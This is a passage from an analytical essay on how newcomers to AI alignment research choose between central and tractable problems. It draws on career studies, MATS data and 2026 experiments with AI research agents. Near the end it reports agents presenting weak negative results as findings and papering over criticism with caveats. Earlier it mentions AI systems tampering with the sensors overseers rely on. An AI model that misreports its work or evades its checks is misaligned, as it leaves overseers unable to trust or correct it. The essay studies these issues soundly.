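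This process can change a field even if newcomers are bold. Suppose 50 of them start on central problems and 50 on tractable ones, and after their first grant 10% of those on central problems continue, compared with 80% of those on tractable ones. That leaves five people on central problems and 40 on tractable ones, so the share on central problems falls from 50% to 11%. After a second round at the same rates, that share is under 2%. Someone who counted only the remaining researchers might conclude that newcomers avoid hard problems, although half of the newcomers had started on one. Foster and colleagues' data on published papers have the same limitation.

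Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers turn away from hard problems before trying them. His example is Carol, who is studying how to elicit latent knowledge and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by hoping that her simpler version will still help or that future AI systems will solve the rest. If Wentworth is right, longer grants alone won't help Carol, because she gives up within seconds regardless of how long her funding lasts.

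Wentworth largely blames recruitment. He says student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had been bringing in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the background to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, and have them form a mostly separate community. In a later comment, he explained that he valued physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them borrow tools from other problems.

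### What his critics dispute

Wentworth assumes that most alignment research misses the central problems, and he links to other essays for the argument. Many of his critics reject this assumption. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Medawar would probably have agreed, since he called research the art of the soluble.

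Another critic pointed out that theorists don't agree on which problems are central. The lists that Wentworth links to differ, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. If most views of the problem are wrong, a newcomer who follows Wentworth's advice could spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that this kind of persistence had historically done about as much damage as streetlighting.

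The reviewer credits Leo Gao with the argument that most work in any field is poor but a few people make progress anyway. Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* then compared alignment research with the research that made AI systems more capable. Many academics dismissed GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed a later influential paper on how performance improves with scale. Experts at the time couldn't tell whether this work was a step towards general intelligence or a dead end, and the same may be true of experimental alignment research now. The comparison shows that experts can fail to recognise work that is on the right path, but it doesn't show that today's popular work is.

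Wentworth replied that he was worried about which work becomes popular, not about how much of it is poor. But he conceded that he doesn't usually count interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, among the approaches he was criticising. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is popular with newcomers, and another commenter thought that too large a share of junior researchers worked on it. Wentworth's complaint therefore covers less of what newcomers do than the essay suggests.

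Wentworth's account of recruitment also conflicts with figures from a commenter giving MATS's perspective. Only about 20% of fellows in roughly the last four programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those MATS accepted were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures cover only MATS, but he names MATS as one of the programmes that Alice and Bob might join. They don't show whether the working professionals had the mathematical background he wants.

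Readers disagreed about whether people like Carol exist. One doubted it, because researchers who discover an important new difficulty tend to gain status. Another insisted that they do, and said people used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third, who teaches people to think through hard problems aloud, said students go quiet when they get stuck, which seems to be when they do the actual thinking. All three accounts could be true of different people, but none is based on watching newcomers choose a project.

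Some of the most useful comments described the commenters' own careers. One said that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This commenter had stopped about six months earlier and was much happier, but would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. These accounts support Wentworth's claim about incentives more directly than Alice and Bob do, since they describe real decisions. But people who agree with an essay are more likely to add a story that supports it, and we can't tell how common these experiences are.

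### A different career system

Much of the evidence that career pressure affects scientists' choices comes from studies of the NIH, HHMI and tenure. These studies cover other fields, mainly biomedicine, so applying their findings to alignment researchers is an inference. Alignment funders might penalise risky work, especially by novices, as the NIH appears to, but some might seek out projects that the NIH would reject.

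Alignment researchers outside universities don't have to prepare for a tenure decision after six years, but no later decision will free them from having to show results either. They are also evaluated over much shorter periods, such as a ten-week fellowship. A permanent job at an AI company may offer a good salary and some security, but the company can move its researchers to another topic, which a university can't easily do to a tenured professor.

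Independent researchers rely on a small number of funders. The commenter who gave MATS's figures said that fellows shouldn't feel pushed so early in their careers to write competitive applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers. The commenter wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore different directions without six-month deadlines.

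Having few funders limits researchers most when those funders agree on what research is promising. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of supporting a project. If they decide independently, a researcher who applies to all five has a 67% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.8⁵). If they all judge projects the same way, her chance is still close to 20%. An unusual project may therefore have little chance of funding even if the researcher can apply to several places.

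Alignment researchers can also gain a reputation through informal posts. On LessWrong, they can publish an unfinished idea and get comments the same day, whereas a biologist may wait months for referees' comments. This could make risky work easier, because a researcher whose approach fails can explain why and still get some credit. In Lukyanov's model, such visibility makes risky projects more attractive. But one reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* had seen unreported failures waste a great deal of effort in cognitive neuroscience, and expected that alignment researchers would also write less about failures than about successes.

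Informal credit has its own biases. Wentworth's essay received 328 points from readers' votes, and the reviewer who defended tractability guessed that it scored so high only because it was so provocative. A newcomer might learn that a bold claim about the field attracts more attention than a careful negative result.

Many people enter alignment because they want to prevent serious harm, so they may care less about publications than other scientists do. This could lead them to prefer a small chance of solving a central problem to a guaranteed paper. But it could also lead them to tractable work, if they think a modest improvement to current AI systems will do more good. Their choice depends on their beliefs about the problem as well as their attitude to risk.

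### Other reasons for the same pattern

Newcomers might favour tractable work because of career pressure, but also because mentors often choose their topics. In MATS's autumn programme, the mentors who study scheming set the general direction of their fellows' projects, and those who build cybersecurity benchmarks assign the projects. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose but wants to approve the project, to make sure it is useful and viable. If most mentors do experiments, most fellows will too, whatever they would have chosen on their own.

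Researchers' skills could produce the same result. In the scoring formula for MATS's empirical track, machine-learning and software engineering together made up 28% of an applicant's score, while mathematics made up 7%. People who score well are likely to be good at experiments and may have little idea how to start on a theoretical problem. It would be sensible for them to choose work that suits their skills, and Heath and Tversky's experiments suggest that they might also feel more comfortable betting on it.

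Some researchers believe that tractable work matters most. One critic in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* called theoretical research on agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real machine-learning models. Another stressed that theorists have few ways to find out whether they are making progress. Researchers with these views would choose experiments even if they had permanent jobs.

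Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive also affect the choice. One commenter argued that anyone who expects it within about five years should work within current methods, because AI companies won't have time to adopt new ones. Suppose a routine project is worth 16 points on average, as in the report's first example, and will finish next year. A long shot with the same average will take ten years. If the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive first and make the long shot useless, the long shot's average falls to 8 points. She should then choose the routine project even if she is indifferent to risk and has all the funding she needs.

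Employers may also draw people towards some topics. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who hears two theories about the dangers of AI and adopts the one that is easier to reconcile with racing ahead. If companies pay for research that fits their plans, newcomers who want jobs will learn to do that research. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* suggested that the programme's mentors, selection process and culture might favour people who want to join the companies that build the largest models. The commenter also noted that ERA, another fellowship, would have two thirds of its fellows work on governance. This suggests that a newcomer's topic can depend a lot on which programme accepts her.

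These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Career pressure | Longer funding leads people to choose slower and riskier problems | Award six-month and two-year grants by lottery to equally promising applicants |
| Available mentors | Topics change when mentors join or leave, even if applicants' preferences stay the same | Compare fellows' first choices with their projects during and after the programme |
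| Skills | People with more relevant training persist longer on hard problems | Give people with different training the same problem, time and pay |
| Sincere belief | More secure funding makes little difference to what people work on | Ask applicants privately which problems matter most, then compare their answers with their projects |
| Expected arrival of advanced AI | People who expect it later choose slower projects | Record forecasts before people choose, and see whether projects change when forecasts do |
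| Employers' needs | Topics follow job openings | Compare job advertisements with the projects newcomers start afterwards |

A grant lottery would be the clearest test of career pressure, because it would assign extra time at random. Researchers would have to record applicants' plans before the draw and then follow every applicant, including those who left the field or spent two years on a problem without success.

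MATS could start with information it already collects. Applicants rank the groups of mentors they want to join, and in summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. If those who got in and those who didn't had similar preferences but were working on different topics a year later, the mentors or the programme probably influenced what the participants worked on. This comparison could reliably detect only a large effect. If about half of the people in each group would otherwise have worked on a given topic, the difference would need to be around 22 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

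## Starting with tractable problems and moving to harder ones later

Many newcomers plan to learn their trade and earn a reputation on safe, tractable projects, then turn to the important problems that drew them to the field. Alon's advice for each career stage follows a similar order.

The plan rests on four assumptions. What a researcher learns on tractable problems has to help with the important ones. Her reputation has to give her the freedom to change direction, and she has to use that freedom once she has it. Finally, the delay has to do little harm, so that solving the important problem still matters when she gets to it.

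### Do scientists make the move?

Most professors who take up a new topic after tenure also keep an old one. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, measured how far physicists moved over longer periods. They studied 14,715 people who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. Subject codes sorted the papers into 67 topics, such as superconductivity and nuclear structure. For each physicist, Jia and colleagues listed how much weight each topic had in the first eight papers (*g*₁) and in the last eight (*g*₂), and calculated the change as

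*J* = 1 − (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖)

*J* is 0 if the topics and their proportions stayed the same, and 1 if the two sets of papers had no topic in common. A physicist who wrote only about superconductivity at first and ended up dividing her papers equally between superconductivity and magnetism would have a *J* of 0.29.

The share of physicists fell exponentially as *J* rose, so most changed their research topics little and very few changed them completely. They often returned to a few core topics and usually chose new topics close to their old ones. They were also more likely to return to a topic they studied recently than to one they left long ago. This is a warning to anyone who plans to put an important problem aside for several years, although the data cover topics that physicists had published on, not topics they hoped to reach.

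Other studies have found broadly similar patterns. *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (2023) found that scientists tend to publish several papers in a row on one topic and mostly make small moves between topics. *Explore with caution* (2019) found more movement among physicists. Most had almost entirely changed their specific interests after four or five years, though they usually stayed in the broad area where they had started. That study compared the first and last years of a career, and a year with only one or two papers can look unusual by chance.

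This evidence doesn't show that scientists were afraid to change topics, because Jia and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model that includes neither job loss nor a dislike of risk. In the model, a scientist walks along a beach, equally likely to step left or right, and publishes a paper whenever she finds a shell. Some spots have many shells, and neighbouring stretches of beach represent similar topics. She tends to end up near where she began.

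Researchers can take on a much harder problem without moving far from their current topic, for example by going from reducing flattery in chatbots to getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Moving from experiments to mathematical theory would be a larger change of topic, and the physicists' careers suggest that few people make one that large, though we don't know how many of those physicists ever intended to. To find out whether starting with tractable problems leads researchers to harder ones, we would need to ask newcomers which problem they eventually want to work on and check years later whether they did.

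### What it costs to change subject

A researcher's reputation may count for less after a move to a new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding situations, and during the Covid-19 pandemic. So scientists can't count on avoiding it by waiting until they are established.

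*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) gives entrenchment as the likely reason, since a scientist's expertise, contacts and reputation all belong to the community she is leaving. If so, her reputation gives her freedom to choose problems mainly near the field where she earned it. Reputation may carry over to more kinds of work in alignment research, where a few funders support many kinds and the same people read about all of them, but nobody has measured this.

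Other explanations are possible. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the preprint, praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards might matter and that the study had under-explored the benefits of moving. Scientists may also move because their old work is going badly, so their next papers might have disappointed even if they had stayed. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2017), announcing Jia and colleagues' results, reported that physicists who moved far published as much as those who stayed. But everyone in that sample had published at least 16 papers, so it left out anyone whose move ended their career early.

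If moving late has large drawbacks, a newcomer might do better to start in the field where she wants to end up. Xiang and colleagues studied the effects of an early move using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant applied in a different field from her last degree. After accounting for grades and other characteristics, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Students who changed field also took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as the others and received similar numbers of citations.

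So early movers lost time and were slightly less likely to be admitted, but their work didn't lose impact, unlike that of the scientists Hill and colleagues studied. That favours moving early, although a committee that is harder on outsiders may admit only the most promising ones. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though this result wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure. A newcomer who wants to work on a central alignment problem later might therefore look for a mentor who already works on it, even if her first project is on something easier.

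### Learning from quick projects

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors MATS fellows, advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he says, they should become more ambitious, working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping a project at the end of a sprint unless it seems truly promising.

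Nanda's reason is that short projects give faster feedback. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to learn whether she chose a good problem. In *My research process*, a series of posts, Nanda writes that early projects with quick partial results can teach people more "than moonshots with year-long feedback loops". Three weeks of three-day projects give a newcomer five outcomes to learn from, while a year on one ambitious project gives her one. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with researchers, similarly says that research gives worse feedback than programming or running a start-up, but it isn't independent support because Nanda was one of the people interviewed.

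These first projects are tractable but not safe, and Nanda expects many to fail. A newcomer doesn't need to publish any of them. He also recommends borrowing a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper, because beginners haven't yet learned to tell promising ideas from poor ones, a skill researchers call taste. Public output matters later, and Nanda calls it a newcomer's best credential at that stage.

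It is less clear how much of this prepares someone for a different kind of problem. Programming and careful experimental design should be useful in almost any empirical work. But Nanda himself warns that research taste "often translates poorly from other fields" and can bring bad habits. A newcomer who learns to recognise a good interpretability experiment may still not know how to spot a good theoretical question.

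The sprints also favour problems that show early progress. Suppose a hard project would eventually succeed but gives an encouraging result in only one sprint out of five. A newcomer who drops it if the first two sprints yield nothing will abandon it 64% of the time (0.8²). In another post in the series, Nanda warns against switching too often to explore anything properly. This advice helps, but a newcomer can't easily tell a slow project from a hopeless one.

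Borrowed problems also go out of date. By September 2025, Nanda thought the field was at the end of a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, and he included some of his own papers in the criticism. He had also given up hope of completely reverse engineering a model, which had once excited him. A student who had joined in a year earlier might have learned useful skills while working on a tractable problem that her mentor no longer thought worth solving.

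### Trying the central problems early

The alignment researcher Nate Soares thinks far too few people in the field work on its hardest problems. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed current research proposals with one such problem in mind, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system to become generally capable very quickly at some point, and he expects that the training that made it behave well will not carry over to its new abilities. In a common analogy, evolution gave people a sex drive that led them to have children, until they became clever enough to invent contraception.

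If Soares is right, a newcomer who spends two years correcting faults in today's models may learn little about whether the corrections will still work in more capable ones. His strongest reason for urgency, from *A central AI alignment problem*, is that "almost nobody is focusing on the technical challenges that seem most central and unavoidable". He adds that his pessimism doesn't come from thinking alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. Neglect is a better reason for newcomers to attempt a problem if the problem isn't close to impossible.

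Nanda's advice includes a counterargument, though he wasn't responding to Soares. He says people usually become convinced of a research direction well before they have correct intuitions. A newcomer may therefore feel certain she has found the central problem when she hasn't, and get no results that reveal the mistake. Someone who agrees with Soares could answer that tractable projects don't reveal this mistake either, because they give quick feedback on other questions. Tractable projects may even make the mistake worse if, as Wentworth claims, funders reward small visible results and researchers never return to the hard problem.

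Both sides have a point, and they disagree more about a newcomer's next two years than about her first two months. Nanda doesn't object to an occasional bold attempt. He thinks it is often a good experience for a researcher to pursue an idea she believes in and discover that it's wrong. Some parts of a central problem also give fast feedback. For example, a newcomer could take a published proposal for making an AI system report what it knows and spend a week looking for a case where the proposal would fail. A more experienced researcher could tell her within days whether the case holds up.

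Hamming's question can help a newcomer keep the hard problem in view while she works on something easier, provided she doesn't limit it, as he did, to problems that someone already knows how to attack. *Research Taste Exercises*, a collection by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, recommends Hamming's talk alongside an "anti-Hamming question" from Andy Matuschak, who asks researchers which problems are most interesting, rather than most important, and why they aren't working on them. Matuschak also admits to rushing at an idea as soon as it seems tractable. Another contributor, Rachel Prudden, suggests that researchers imagine another group has already published their planned paper and ask whether they would be excited to read it. A newcomer could do this before every sprint with almost no effort.

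### The price of waiting

The plan comes from sciences in which researchers can usually put off the important problems. A biologist who starts working on the origin of life at 45 instead of 30 will probably find it still unsolved and just as interesting. But alignment researchers may have to solve their hard problems before advanced AI arrives.

Suppose a newcomer who starts right away on an important problem makes 1 unit of progress a year. Two months of quick projects would raise her rate to 1.5 units a year, and two years of tractable research would raise it to 2. The table shows her total progress before advanced AI arrives.

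| Years until advanced AI | Starts immediately | Prepares for two months | Prepares for two years | Prepares for two years, with a 50% chance of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.25 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.25 | 2 | 1 |

With these invented rates, two years of preparation beats two months only if more than seven and a half years remain. If she thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, two months of preparation yields an expected 9.5 units and two years yields 9. The last column matters at least as much as the deadline, because if there is only an even chance that she makes the move, two years of preparation is worse than starting immediately, even with ten years to go.

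The table assigns no value to the tractable work itself, and many alignment researchers would disagree with that. If correcting today's models also makes future ones safer, the two years aren't wasted. The table also assumes that someone who starts on the hard problem immediately never improves, although she would presumably learn something from trying. Still, the case for a short apprenticeship holds for a much wider range of deadlines than the case for a long one.

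### Research that AI systems can already do

In 2026, a newcomer also has to ask whether people will still be doing the tractable work she plans to learn from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received scores on several benchmarks and tried again.

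For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the group submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

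Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with roughly four human ideas per fault. If all the attempts had been equally good on average and varied equally, the best one would have come from the agents about 97% of the time (150 out of 154). The result shows that agents can try many more ideas than a person, not that their ideas are better. That may still matter to an employer. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use at the study's rate of $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

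Starting from a human idea didn't help much either. In 30 more runs, agents given one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had already read the same human research, so the experiment shows only that an extra suggestion added little.

All this applies to faults that somebody has already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes vague tasks on which people can't easily judge the work, so agents could produce a convincing solution with a serious error that nobody notices. Many of the problems that Soares and Wentworth consider central are tasks of this kind.

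Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits to work on each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

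The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

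Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues have published many of their materials so that other experts can judge them.

### Cheaper results and cheaper experiments

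These studies may mean that safe projects are losing their value to newcomers. Taking a known fault, trying a new training method and reporting a higher benchmark score has been a sensible first project, but Chen and colleagues' agents did this 1,601 times. Even if a newcomer learns as much from such a project as before, finishing it is weaker evidence of her skill. Suppose half of all applicants are skilled, and that skilled applicants finish such a project 90% of the time and others 30%. An employer who sees a finished project should then be 75% confident that the applicant is skilled. If agents raise the two success rates to 95% and 80%, the employer should be only 54% confident.

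Newcomers might respond by offering unusual ideas, since the agents tended to propose similar ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. But when Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that accepted only novel proposals, the winning methods on two faults scored higher for novelty than the human ideas did. It may be safer for newcomers to do work that the agents need before they can start, such as noticing a new kind of failure and building a good test for it. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, and they list failures that nobody can yet measure as a main obstacle to automation.

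The more hopeful reading is that newcomers can now test more risky ideas. A fellow with ten weeks might once have had time to try one. If agents do the engineering and she can try six, each with a 10% chance of working, her chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 47%. She could then follow Hamming's advice without risking the whole fellowship on one attempt. Nanda described a milder version of this in September 2025, writing that his MATS fellows had become strikingly better within six months, which he attributed partly to better language models.

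That calculation assumes she can trust the tests. Kirgis and colleagues' agents often tested promising ideas with poor experiments and then reported that the ideas had failed. If agents miss half the good ideas this way, her chance of success falls from 47% to 26%. She could catch some of these mistakes herself, but only if she can tell a fair test from a poor one. Beginners lack that judgement, and Nanda's quick projects are supposed to teach it.

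The second reading therefore gives her a reason to keep a short apprenticeship, but to spend more of it designing and checking experiments and less carrying them out. It gives her little reason to spend a two-year apprenticeship on work that agents can already do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. A newcomer who plans to prepare for two years has to guess which of the agents' weaknesses will remain when she finishes.
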